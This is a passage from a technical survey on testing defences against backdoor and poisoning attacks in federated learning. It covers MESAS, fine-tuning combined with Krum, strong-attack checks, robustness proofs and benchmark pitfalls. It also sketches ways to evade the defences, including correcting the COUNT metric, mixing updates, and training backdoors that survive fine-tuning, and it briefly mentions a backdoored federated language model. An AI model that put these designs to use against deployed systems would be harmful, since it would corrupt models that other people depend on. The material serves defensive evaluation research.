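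MESAS can also discard many honest clients. In a test with a clean-label backdoor, where the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already have the target label, it rejected nine of the 11 honest models. Accuracy barely fell because the data were IID and the test lasted one round. It would fall more if the clients' data differed, as with hospitals that treat different patients.

Choosing the significance level is also difficult, because it depends on how uneven the data is. Krauß and Dmitrienko set it to 0.0001 for IID data and 0.03 for the most uneven data, and they name this dependence as the main limitation of MESAS. With six measures, each given three tests on each of 18 layers and on the whole model, there are 342 tests. At a level of 0.03, about ten of them would be significant by chance in a round without an attacker, unless the server corrects for the number of tests.

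### Is COUNT really out of reach?

The case for MESAS depends on whether its six measures conflict, so that no attack can satisfy them all, or whether the attacker's training method was too weak to find one that does. The measures are taken over 18 layers and the whole model, which gives 114 numbers per client, while the network has about 11 million parameters. Many different updates therefore produce the same 114 numbers, so the measures are unlikely to conflict inherently.

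COUNT seems easy for an attacker to correct after training. Suppose a malicious update is (0.5, −0.3, −0.02, −0.01, 0.4) and honest clients increase three parameters. The attacker can raise COUNT from two to three by changing −0.01 to 0.01. EUCL, MIN and MAX stay the same because the size of every change is unaltered, and COS and VAR barely change.

The same correction changes the update only slightly in a large model. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, raising COUNT by 1% of all parameters moves the update by about 0.3% of its length, and raising it by 5% moves it by about 3%. An attacker could apply the correction layer by layer. This is only a design, and the small changes might matter for the backdoor, but the correction needs no gradient, so COUNT's zero gradient does not prevent it.

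Fenaux and colleagues also expect MESAS to fail. They argue that its design resembles Krum's, that their attack breaks Krum, and that Krauß and Dmitrienko did not test an attacker who sees the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues could not test this conjecture because no code for MESAS was available.

The comparison with Krum is inexact. The attack on Krum mixes the backdoored update with the honest mean, which is usually shorter than any single honest update because the clients' differences partly cancel. Krum favours such a central update, but MESAS tests for unusually small values as well as large ones, so it might flag the mixture. The attacker would do better to mix in a single honest client's update, using a different honest client for each malicious one. If the backdoor's share of the mixture is tiny, all six measures will be close to an honest client's and the update should pass.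 The main uncertainty is how large that share can be before a test flags the update.

AutoAdapt, the later attack by Krauß and colleagues, would also be a stronger test than the weighted loss because it handles many limits at once. No successful attack on MESAS seems to have been published, but this is weak evidence that MESAS is strong, because there is no public code and the correction for COUNT is untested.

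### Hammer and Anvil: an attack between two thresholds

MESAS only filters, so a malicious update that passes goes into the average at full strength. Fenaux and colleagues instead combine a step that stops large deviations, the anvil, with one that removes small ones, the hammer. They define the deviation of an attack in a given round as the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

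$$\delta = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n-m}\sum_{\text{honest}} u_i\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{malicious}} u_i\Big] \right\rVert$$

The expectations average over the randomness in the clients' data and training. The argument then has three parts:

- The larger $\delta$ is, the more the malicious updates stand out. Above some threshold $\delta_1$, a filter or robust average stops the backdoor.
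- The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer the trained model is to an honest one, and the less fine-tuning has to change. Below some threshold $\delta_2$, fine-tuning removes the backdoor.
- An attack can therefore succeed only if $\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1$.

If a filter stops every deviation above 6 and fine-tuning removes every deviation below 4, the attacker has to aim between 4 and 6. If the designer strengthens fine-tuning until it removes every deviation below 7, no deviation works. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that the ranges covered by the two steps can overlap in this way.

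As they acknowledge, the conjecture is trivially true if accuracy doesn't matter, since a server can always remove a backdoor by replacing the weights with random ones. It is interesting only if the thresholds overlap while the model stays useful.

The theory also explains why some earlier combinations fail. In Fenaux and colleagues' reading, FLAME has steps against large angles and lengths but none that removes a small deviation sent by many clients. Another defence combines fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes parts of the network that ordinary inputs seldom use. Both steps remove weak backdoors, but neither stops a large deviation.

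### Results of the combined defences

Fenaux and colleagues' hammer adapts super-fine-tuning, a method from *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. The original schedule reached a rate of 0.1, over 300 times the rate used to train the model. In the hammer, the server limits the size of each training step and runs the schedule once, after the last round of federated training.

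On CIFAR-10 with eight malicious clients out of 20, fine-tuning reduced the attacks' success rates from 98% or more to 13.66% with FLAME, 26.87% with Krum and 35.51% with Multi-Metrics. Fine-tuning combined with clipping still failed against four malicious clients, and fine-tuning combined with median-of-means failed against two.

The first version of the paper shows how the outcome depends on the number of malicious clients. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images and, for eight malicious clients, accuracy on ordinary images. The attack on Krum is the earlier one, which used a formula instead of bisection.

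| First step | 1 malicious | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy with 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 98.7% | 82.2% |
| Clipping | 17.3% | 40.3% | 67.9% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Median-of-means | 4.8% | 84.7% | 96.7% | 90.8% | 81.8% |
| Krum | 11.7% | 10.9% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 76.0% |

Neither step is enough alone. Fine-tuning without a first step failed in every column, and the attack on Krum without fine-tuning almost always succeeded. Combining the two steps clearly improved the defence against an attacker who saw every honest update, which is good evidence for the approach.

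The two failures fit the theory better than they first appear to. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics can all reject an update, so a threshold $\delta_1$ is meaningful for them. Clipping and median-of-means limit how far an update of any size can move the result, but they never reject one. An attacker therefore loses nothing by exceeding the limit, and there is no $\delta_1$ above which the backdoor disappears.

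Krum with fine-tuning also limited the backdoor in further tests in the first version. With non-IID data and one, two, four or eight malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded on at least 96.8% of triggered images before fine-tuning and on fewer than half afterwards. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the rates after fine-tuning ranged from 8.6% to 23.9%.

The 50% threshold for a successful attack favours the defender. In Fenaux and colleagues' experiments where Krum kept the backdoor out, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was about 2% to 4%, so a rate of 26.87% means fine-tuning weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. An attacker who can submit several triggered inputs may be satisfied with one success in four.

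### The cost in accuracy

In the first version, fine-tuning on 2,000 images after Krum lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points, except in one case where it raised a poor model's accuracy by seven points. On MNIST, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. With non-IID data, the change ranged from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 3.5.

These figures leave out the accuracy lost to Krum itself. With eight malicious clients, the undefended model had an accuracy of 84.6%, while Krum with fine-tuning ended at 76.0%, so the whole defence lowered accuracy by almost nine points. When ordinary attacks failed and Krum selected honest updates, the final accuracy was only about 74%. The adaptive attacker's update had included an average of honest updates, which improved the model. A server that uses this defence and never meets such an attacker would probably lose more accuracy than one that does.

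Fine-tuning lowers accuracy much more when the server has fewer clean images. With 500 images, the Krum combination again kept the attack's success rate below 50% in all eight tests, but accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points, to between 57% and 64%. Median-of-means appeared to improve, keeping the rate below 50% in seven of eight tests, up from three with 2,000 images. In one of those seven, however, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 33.0%, too low for the model to be usable.

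Fenaux and colleagues suggest that less data removes backdoors better because the model overfits the few images and overwrites what it learned before. But they also allowed larger training steps with less data, limiting step size to 5 or 10 with 500 images and to 1 or 2 with 2,000 images. The larger steps alone could have done more damage to both the backdoor and the model. Testing both amounts of data with the same limit would separate the two effects.

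A real server would also have to choose that limit without seeing the attack's success rate, though accuracy helps it decide when to stop. For Krum with 2,000 images, accuracy and the success rate both settled by about the 20th of 100 passes through the data.

The operator should also check that federated learning with the defence is still more accurate than training on the server's clean data alone. On MNIST, the server's 2,400 clean images alone gave 94.7% accuracy, compared with at least 97.4% for the combined defence. This check matters more on CIFAR-10, where the defence lowers accuracy more.

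### Can one number describe an attack?

In every attack on these combinations, the attacker chose the malicious updates without taking fine-tuning into account. Fenaux and colleagues justify this with their Proposition 3, that the best attack on the first step is also the best attack on the combination. They reason that the attacker already looks for the largest deviation that the first step accepts, and that larger deviations are harder for fine-tuning to remove, so the attacker has nothing further to optimise.

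The reasoning is correct if $\delta$ alone determines whether a backdoor survives. It also gives the evaluator a useful attack without simulating 100 passes of fine-tuning for every candidate, which would take a lot of computation. Although the attacks ignore fine-tuning, Fenaux and colleagues measure success on the fine-tuned model, so they don't count an attack as successful just because it passes Krum.

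But two updates with the same $\delta$ can survive fine-tuning very differently. Suppose the loss on ordinary data rises steeply when one parameter changes and hardly at all when another does, with curvatures $c$ of 1 and 0.01. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the deviation in each parameter by

$$(1 - 0.1\,c)^{\tau}$$

after $\tau$ steps. After 100 steps, a deviation of one unit in the steep parameter has shrunk to about 0.00003, while one unit in the flat parameter is still 0.90. Even a deviation of 0.1 in the flat parameter leaves 0.09. If the filter accepted one unit in the steep parameter but only half a unit in the flat one, Proposition 3 would send the attacker to the steep one, where fine-tuning erases almost everything.

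Real backdoors are more complicated, but research outside federated learning also suggests that where they are in the model matters. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhu, 2023) found that backdoors tend to involve neurons with large weights, and that plain fine-tuning barely changed the size of those weights and failed to remove a backdoor.

Fenaux and colleagues' own results provide a more direct test. In the first version, they tested fine-tuning, without any first step, against several existing attacks. They class model replacement as an attack with large updates and Neurotoxin as one with small updates. Neurotoxin hides a backdoor in parameters that honest training changes little. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of model replacement from 99.8% to 6.3% but that of Neurotoxin only from 100% to 99.0%, although the theory predicts that it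 should work better against Neurotoxin. The results were similar when the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole image, with success rates after fine-tuning of 3.5% for model replacement and 99.99% for Neurotoxin.

This reversal is a serious problem for the claim that small deviations are easy to remove. The labels "large" and "small" describe the attacks in general, and measured values of $\delta$ might not match them. The number of rounds may also matter. Model replacement can plant a backdoor in one round, whereas small updates in every round may embed it more deeply. Either way, the size of one round's deviation would be a poor guide to what fine-tuning can remove.

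The results with clipping support the same conclusion. Each attacker scales its updates to the clipping limit, so adding attackers should leave $\delta$ roughly unchanged. Yet the success rate after fine-tuning rose from 17% with one malicious client to 84% with eight. Fenaux and colleagues could reasonably reply that both thresholds depend on the number of attackers. If so, a designer who shows that the thresholds overlap for two attackers has not shown that they overlap for eight.

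The definition of $\delta$ is also a problem, because it averages over the malicious clients. If two of them deviate by the same amount in opposite directions, $\delta$ is zero even though both updates are far from the honest ones. A filter that rejects one and accepts the other would let through a large deviation that $\delta$ does not capture.

A weaker hint comes from the attack on Krum, which uses the formula in one version of the paper and bisection in another. Bisection finds the largest malicious update that Krum accepts, so by Proposition 3 its backdoor should be at least as persistent as the formula's. With eight malicious clients, however, the success rate after fine-tuning was 26.87% with bisection and 36.28% with the formula. Other changes between the versions, or chance variation over three runs, could explain this difference.

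### Attacks built to survive fine-tuning

The first version of the paper includes one attack designed to resist fine-tuning, called Forget-Me-Not. It targets super-fine-tuning in centralised training, where one party trains the model on its own data. Fenaux and colleagues adapted it to federated learning, with eight malicious clients out of 20. At the end of training, the attack had a success rate of 95.5% and the model had an accuracy of 83.8%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 images cut the success rate to 35.7% and lowered accuracy by about five points. They concluded that the attack is ineffective against their version of fine-tuning.

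Another result in the same paper casts doubt on this conclusion. Ordinary backdoors from eight malicious clients kept a success rate of 98.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of data, and they survived at every step limit the researchers tried. So an attack designed to survive fine-tuning survived it much less well than attacks that were not. The most likely explanation is that Forget-Me-Not lost its advantage when it was moved from one party's training to an average over 20 clients. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a working attack of this kind would do.

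The test also left out the first step, Krum, so the attack faced only fine-tuning. The attacks tested against Krum and fine-tuning together were not designed to withstand fine-tuning. No experiment in the paper uses an attack designed to get past both steps.

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, attribute the success of fine-tuning defences to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. They make the backdoor last by using techniques from continual learning, a field that tries to prevent such forgetting. Their group, MAIL-Research, reports in slides that the method helps existing attacks get past advanced fine-tuning defences. The results show that an attacker can train a backdoor to resist fine-tuning, but they come from centralised training, where the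 attacker controls the whole process, so they too might not carry over to one client among many.

Fine-tuning still works against backdoors that lack this resistance. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a malicious server that plants advertisements in the answers of a federated language model. The backdoor gradually faded when clients fine-tuned the received model on a few batches of honest data. The paper leaves making the backdoor more persistent to future work.

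No reply to Hammer and Anvil seems to have appeared yet. The missing experiment would have a full-information attacker try both to pass Krum and to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning. While training its backdoored update, the attacker would regularly copy the aggregated model, fine-tune the copy on its own clean data and measure the backdoor loss on it. It would then adjust the original update to lower that loss. To save computation, it could simulate only a few fine-tuning steps during training and run 20 passes to compare the best candidates, since the success rate settles by then in the Krum experiments. As before, it would use bisection to keep the update acceptable to Krum.

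The server fine-tunes only once, after the last round, so the attacker could concentrate this effort on the later rounds. Fenaux and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can run this test on the combination with Krum, but they cannot easily run it on MESAS.

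## Telling a robust defence from a weak attack

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful update. The measured success rate is low whether the defence stops every such update or the search missed one. Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a trained classifier, suggests that the search is often at fault. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, re-examined 13 published defences, all of which stronger attacks can break. For 11 of them, the original attack could not reliably find a weakness that was known to exist. Khan and colleagues likewise blame weak attacks for a false sense of security in federated learning.

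### Five checks on the attack

An attack has to succeed with the defence switched off before its failure against the defence can count as evidence that the defence works. Fenaux and colleagues reached a success rate of 99.62% against a plain average with one malicious client out of 20. If a backdoor reaches only 30% without the defence, the evaluator should check that the trigger is the same in training and testing, that the attacker scales its update for the right number of clients, and that it trains on enough poisoned examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for tests with adversarial examples, recommends removing only the protective parts of a defence and keeping any other changes that came with it, which in federated learning might include a lower learning rate. If the attack still fails, the training settings are blocking it, and the evaluator has to adapt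 the attack to them.

The attack should also break each step on its own, followed by a plain average, with the attack's objective recomputed for that step. If it beats clipping but not the filter, either the code that handles the filter has a fault or the filter is strong. In both cases, the evaluator should concentrate on the filter. If the attack beats every step separately but fails against the combination, it may be balancing the steps' constraints badly, or the combination may be stronger than its parts.

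Giving an attacker more malicious clients, knowledge or computing time should never make its best attack weaker. An attacker with eight clients can let four of them behave honestly, so its best attack does at least as much harm as the best attack with four. If the success rate falls as the attacker gains resources, this suggests that the search for an attack was weak, unless the fall is within random variation or the server has changed its settings. In the experiments with fine-tuning after median-of-means, eight malicious clients had a lower success rate than four, so a stronger eight-client attack probably existed. The evaluator can fix this by starting the larger search from the best attack found by the smaller one. To check whether the search had enough computing time, the evaluator can keep doubling the number of search steps until the success rate stops rising.

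On a tiny problem, the optimiser's result should match that of an exhaustive search. With five clients, one malicious, and two parameters, a grid of 200 by 200 candidates requires only 40,000 runs of the defence and no training. If the grid finds a more harmful update than the optimiser, the evaluator should compare the two updates' scores under the attack's objective. If the grid's update scores better, the optimiser is at fault and needs smaller steps or another method, but if it scores worse, the objective is at fault. In the ten-client example, counting surviving values is a faulty objective of this kind, and trying all pairs of values would reveal the fault. An optimiser that passes this check may still fail with millions of parameters.

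Searches from several starting points should end at similar levels of harm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends at least ten random starts. In federated learning, the evaluator can also start from the honest mean, a backdoored update and a copy of one honest client's update. If three searches end at harms of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the first two got stuck, and the third may have too. The evaluator should keep the most harmful result and add starting points until several of the most harmful results are similar, though this similarity means little if the starting points were all alike.

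### Planting a weakness

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether an attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. For each test image, they kept most of the defended network but trained a new final layer to classify the original image one way and certain slightly altered copies another way, so each image had at least one known adversarial example within the permitted distance.

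One published attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of images in the test. The evaluation code had allowed some of the network's internal averages to change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze these averages and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test on every image. The corrected attack also reduced the original defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

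In a federated version of this test, the evaluator could save a malicious update that succeeds against a plain average, loosen the filter just enough to admit it, and start the attack's search from a different point. The search should find an update at least as harmful as the saved one. If random guessing finds one just as often, the planted weakness is too easy to find for the test to be informative.

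Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test for defences with a detector, which resembles a filter. The attack had to find an example that the detector accepted in the first version, and an example that it rejected in the second. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. One published attack targeted only the classifier, so it succeeded in 26% of cases in the first version and 63% in the second. An attack that also targeted the detector cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

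An attack can pass the test and still be faulty. One attack passed even though the original evaluation had used it incorrectly. The attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes.

### Logging the attack step by step

The final success rate does not show where an attack failed, so the evaluator should log each round. After each step of the defence, the evaluator records which malicious updates survive, what share of the average they would have, and how much harm would remain if the server averaged the surviving updates at that point. For a backdoor, harm can be measured by how far the average moves in the backdoor direction. If the server takes a median, clients have no clear share of the result, so the evaluator can replace the malicious updates with honest ones, rerun the remaining steps and record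 how much the result changes.

In a hypothetical failed attack, four of 20 clients are malicious. The server discards updates whose cosine distance from its own clean update exceeds 0.50, clips the rest to length 1 and averages them. The backdoor direction is at right angles to the server's update, and the honest updates do not move the average in that direction. The malicious updates have length 3 before clipping and a cosine distance of 0.02 from the server's update. The backdoor works on only 6% of triggered inputs.

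| Stage | Malicious updates left | Their share of the average | Harm left, original attack | Harm left, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 4 of 4 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| After the filter | 4 of 4 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| After clipping | 4 of 4 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The filter increases the harm because it discards four honest clients, and clipping then removes two thirds of that harm. This reduction is weak evidence that clipping defeats the attack, because the attack uses very little of the angle the filter permits. The malicious updates have a cosine distance of 0.02, and the filter allows 0.50. They stayed close to the server's direction because the attack penalised unusual directions and computed harm before clipping, when making the updates longer still increased the harm.

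Computing harm after clipping fixes this. Making the updates longer then brings no benefit, so the search turns them to a cosine distance of 0.48. The remaining harm is more than four times as large, although the same number of updates survive and their share is unchanged. The evaluator still has to train the model to find out whether this much harm is enough to plant the backdoor.

If four updates survive in the attacker's simulation but none survive on the real server, the simulation and the server are probably running different code or receiving different inputs. If measured harm stays high to the end but the backdoor rarely works, that measure is a poor proxy for the attacker's goal.

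### Attacking the whole defence with a simple objective

An adaptive attack can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the designers' own. Several of the paper's principles also apply to federated learning.

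Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the full defence, or something close to it, and avoiding extra terms in the objective. If the attacker computes harm on the final aggregate, a rejected update usually scores badly without a separate penalty. Tramèr and colleagues also advise looking for the one or two parts that a complicated defence depends on. An attacker can design its update against those parts, but the evaluator has to judge the result on the whole defence.

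They also recommend keeping the attack simple so that its failures are easier to diagnose. An objective with five penalties has five weights, and any of them could cause a failure. It is better to start with the harm alone and add a term only when the log shows which step is removing the harm.

The objective must also be consistent, meaning that a better score always gives a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues found objectives for which even a perfect optimiser could fail to produce a successful attack. Fang and colleagues' undirected objective has this fault against the trimmed mean, where it made the model slightly more accurate. To check for consistency, the evaluator can generate 50 varied updates and rank them by score and by the damage they do after passing through the real defence. If the rankings disagree near the top, a longer search will not help.

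Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. AutoAdapt is consistent with this, because it automates the weights but leaves the attacker to decide what to measure and constrain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack has to come after the defence is complete. If the designers change the defence in response to an attack, they need a new attack for the new version.

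### When gradients mislead the search

Many attacks follow a gradient, which predicts how a small change to the update will affect the objective. Clustering can make this prediction wrong. While the clusters stay the same, the gradient may show that moving away from the honest updates increases the harm. But with another step, the malicious update may leave the selected cluster and lose its direct contribution. The evaluator can detect this by taking steps of several sizes, running the real defence after each, and comparing the actual change in the objective with the predicted one.

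Sorting can make the attacker's gradients misleading when malicious clients send identical values. Suppose five clients send 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and the three in the middle are malicious. Moving one of the 3s slightly leaves the median at 3, but moving all three together moves the median by the same amount. A gradient computed separately for each client may assign the whole effect to one copy and none to the others. The attacker can avoid this by treating the three updates as one variable.

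With a random defence, the gradient from one draw shows only how to beat that draw. The usual remedy, called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over many draws. Averaging over 25 independent draws reduces the random error to a fifth of that from a single draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests first fixing the randomness at one value. If the attack fails against this fixed version, it is probably not working properly, and averaging over more draws will not fix it.

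When a step of the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real step to compute the score and uses a smooth surrogate only to compute the gradient. An error in the surrogate may then send the search in a poor direction, but it cannot make a rejected update look successful.

One useful check is to compare the gradient-based attack with a search that needs no gradients, such as a line search along random directions. If the gradient-free search finds a more harmful attack, the gradients are probably misleading. Designers sometimes object to this check. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, a defence that fails once one line of its code is corrected. Sabre's designers replied that their threat model covered only attacks that use gradients. That is a weak justification, because a threat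 model should limit what attackers know and control, not which algorithm they run.

### What a proof adds

The damage done by a successful attack is a lower bound on the worst case, and a theorem can provide an upper bound. If both use the same measure of damage, the worst case lies between them.

The main definition for combined rules is $(f, \kappa)$-robustness, from *Fixing by Mixing*. Its $f$ is the number of malicious clients, written $m$ here, with $m < n/2$. A rule $A$ is robust in this sense if, for any updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-m$ of them with mean $b_S$,

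$$\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n) - b_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-m} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - b_S \rVert^2$$

The condition covers every group because the server does not know which clients are honest. For the honest group, it keeps the aggregate's distance from the mean of the honest updates to at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the root-mean-square distance of those updates from their mean. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $m/(n-2m)$.

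Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours before a robust rule, changes $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8m}{n-m}(\kappa + 1)$$

For a rule with $\kappa = 6$ and one malicious client out of 20, mixing lowers the limit to 2.95. With four malicious clients, the same formula gives 14, worse than the original 6. The formula cannot show any improvement once a ninth or more of the clients are malicious.

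Mixing may still help in such cases. The paper tested it on handwritten digits split very unevenly among clients, with four malicious clients out of 17, and recorded the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Mixing raised that figure from 10% to 70% for Krum, from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean, and from 58% to 75% for the geometric median. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, however, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy without mixing and 81% with it, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have chosen the version without mixing, even though its lowest accuracy across the five was worse.

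Clipping before a robust rule can also preserve a guarantee. The relevant proofs are by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, the paper on clipping described earlier under its later title, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*. Although clipping to a fixed length leaves no finite $\kappa$ that holds for all inputs, its effect in a particular round can be small. If it shortens $c$ of the $h$ honest updates and leaves at least one unchanged, it adds at most $c/(h-c)$ to $\kappa$. With 16 honest clients, shortening four adds 0.33, while shortening 15 adds 15. The adaptive threshold always leaves enough honest updates unchanged to keep the addition below a known limit:

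$$\kappa' \le \kappa + \frac{2m}{n-2m}$$

Combining these results gives a limit for a defence that clips adaptively, mixes and then applies a robust rule. With one malicious client out of 20 and $\kappa = 6$ for the last rule, the limit is 2.95 + 0.11 = 3.06. If the honest updates are typically 2 units from their mean, the aggregate stays within 3.5 units of that mean. If the strongest attack found moves the aggregate 1.1 units, the worst case lies between 1.1 and 3.5 units, and better attacks or proofs could narrow that range. If an attack moved the aggregate 4 units, the evaluator should look for a mistake in the code or the proof.

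After adaptive clipping, rules that select or average the clipped updates, such as Krum, return an aggregate no longer than the longest honest update. Allouah and colleagues state this for any robust rule, but it is false for the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three clients, one of them malicious, send (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). All three updates have length 1.41, so clipping changes nothing, but their median is (1, 1, 1), with length 1.73. The limit on $\kappa$ for adaptive clipping does not depend on the incorrect statement.

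### What the bounds leave out

Defences that end with noise or fine-tuning do not satisfy this definition. Like fixed-length clipping, these steps can change the result even when all honest updates are identical, so FLAME and the Hammer and Anvil combinations have no finite $\kappa$. They may still be robust, but evidence for that has to come from testing them against attacks or from a different kind of theorem.

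A limit on distance also leaves the direction open, which is what the inner product manipulation attack exploits. Theorems about the whole of training address this partly. With robust gradient descent, suitable step sizes and $T$ rounds, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the returned model $\hat w$ satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat w) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T}$$

where $L_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, $L^*$ its lowest possible value, $L$ a limit on how fast gradients change, and $G^2$ a limit on the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. The last term disappears as training gets longer, but the first remains, and it is larger when clients' data are more uneven. The theorem assumes that each client sends one gradient computed on all its data, so it does not cover clients that train for several passes per round.

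The theorem also bounds only the gradient of the honest loss. A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat around the model, which does not guarantee high accuracy in a neural network. Nor does a small gradient protect against backdoors that honest data do not reveal. Zhang and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors, which use rare inputs, such as digits from historical documents in a model trained on modern handwriting. The model can misclassify these inputs with almost no effect on the honest clients' loss.

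A backdoor may also need only a small change to the model, and a limit on the aggregate's total distance from the honest mean doesn't stop an attacker from concentrating that distance in a few parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically differ from their mean by 0.001 in each parameter. Their typical distance from the mean is then 1, and with $\kappa = 3.06$ the limit allows the aggregate to be 1.75 away. If an attacker could concentrate all of that distance in 10,000 parameters, they could shift each one by 0.0175, more than 17 times the normal variation.

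Two malicious clients broke median-of-means despite a proved limit on each update's influence. An evaluator can check whether a theorem's limit is tight enough by training a backdoor directly into the model while keeping the total change within the distance the theorem allows. If the backdoor works, the theorem alone does not rule it out, even if no known attack can get that change past the defence.

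## Designing the evaluation and reporting it

Even a strong attack gives a misleading result if the evaluator runs it on a task that is too easy or uses the wrong measure of harm. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and identified six such pitfalls. They measured the effects on three defences, mostly on the trimmed mean. All the attacks in the table are untargeted.

| Pitfall | How common in the 50 papers | One measured effect |
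|---|---|---|
| Datasets that are easy to defend | About 30% rely on MNIST | The trimmed mean lost under 1% accuracy on MNIST and up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| IID data | About 50% | Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as the data became more uneven |
| Slow training (FedSGD) | About 40% | An attack cost 15 points over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD and 2 points over 50 rounds of federated averaging |
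| Small systems only | 76% never test the cross-device form | On a large network with under 5% malicious clients, plain averaging withstood the attack |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack lowered accuracy to 51%, where an older one reached 59% |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% | Under attack, overall accuracy was 48% but the average over classes was 27% |

Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that 30% of these papers use MNIST alone, but they list it as the only dataset for six of the 50 papers and as one of several for another 29. The 30% may instead be MNIST's share of all the dataset choices. They also give the loss on MNIST as under 1% in one place and as a fall from 98% to 96% in another. Both losses are tiny compared with the one on CIFAR-10, so MNIST alone is a very weak test of a defence.

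The term "non-IID" covers data with different degrees of unevenness across clients. Researchers usually divide a standard dataset among simulated clients, and Khan and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Fang and colleagues' method sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients in the same group then have IID data, and all clients hold about the same amount. The Dirichlet method draws each client's mix of classes at random, and a smaller value of its parameter $\alpha$ makes the mixes more uneven. Clients then differ in how much data and which classes they hold, as real clients do.

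On images of clothing, accuracy under attack fell from 84% to 75% across the first method's range and from 80% to 59% across the second's. Without an attack, accuracy fell by only two points with the Dirichlet method. An evaluator should therefore name the method and its parameter, and preferably include a dataset already divided by user.

The last pitfall, reporting only average accuracy, can make a damaged model look robust. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class but one. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 43% for a model trained on the full dataset. Accuracy had stayed high on the common class, which raised the overall figure, but the average over classes was only 27%. Averages over clients hide similar differences. On handwritten characters, the attack lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy for most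 individual clients was below 66%.

### What the benchmarks add

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues seems to contradict the advice against simple attacks. It covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training algorithm and data distribution. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over the defences was 71% without an attack. Random noise lowered it to 50%, about as much as Fang and colleagues' attack did, and reversing the signs of honest updates lowered it to 54%. Min-Max lowered it only to 66%, and the attack from *A Little Is Enough* to 70%.

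These averages are a poor guide to the worst case for any one defence. Some of the 17 defences let large updates through, and noise does a lot of damage against those. Many of the sophisticated attacks ran with fixed settings. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result of *A Little Is Enough* to a formula that sets the size of the malicious shift too low on CIFAR-10, and say the attack needs manual tuning. The ranking also changed on handwritten digits, where that attack did more damage than noise. Simple attacks belong in a test because they are easy to run and sometimes expose a basic fault, but surviving them is no evidence that a defence can withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

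Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks did more damage when the training algorithm was FedSGD, while most backdoors worked better when clients trained for several passes per round. On IID digits, the average success rate of the Neurotoxin backdoor was 15% with FedSGD and 75% with several passes. Testing a backdoor defence only with FedSGD may therefore make it look stronger than it is. The safest choice is to test with the algorithm that the intended deployment would use.

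Faulty code can distort results as much as a poor choice of dataset. In *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoors, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report errors in several published attacks. Most attack code adds the trigger after rescaling the image, although a real attacker can only change the original image. One attack, A3FL, became much weaker after they corrected the range of values it allowed in poisoned images. The code for another, 3DFed, had a mistake in its copy of a defence that made the defence much worse at detecting malicious updates. An evaluator who downloads an attack should first check that it works against plain averaging and that any defence in the same package matches the paper that describes it.

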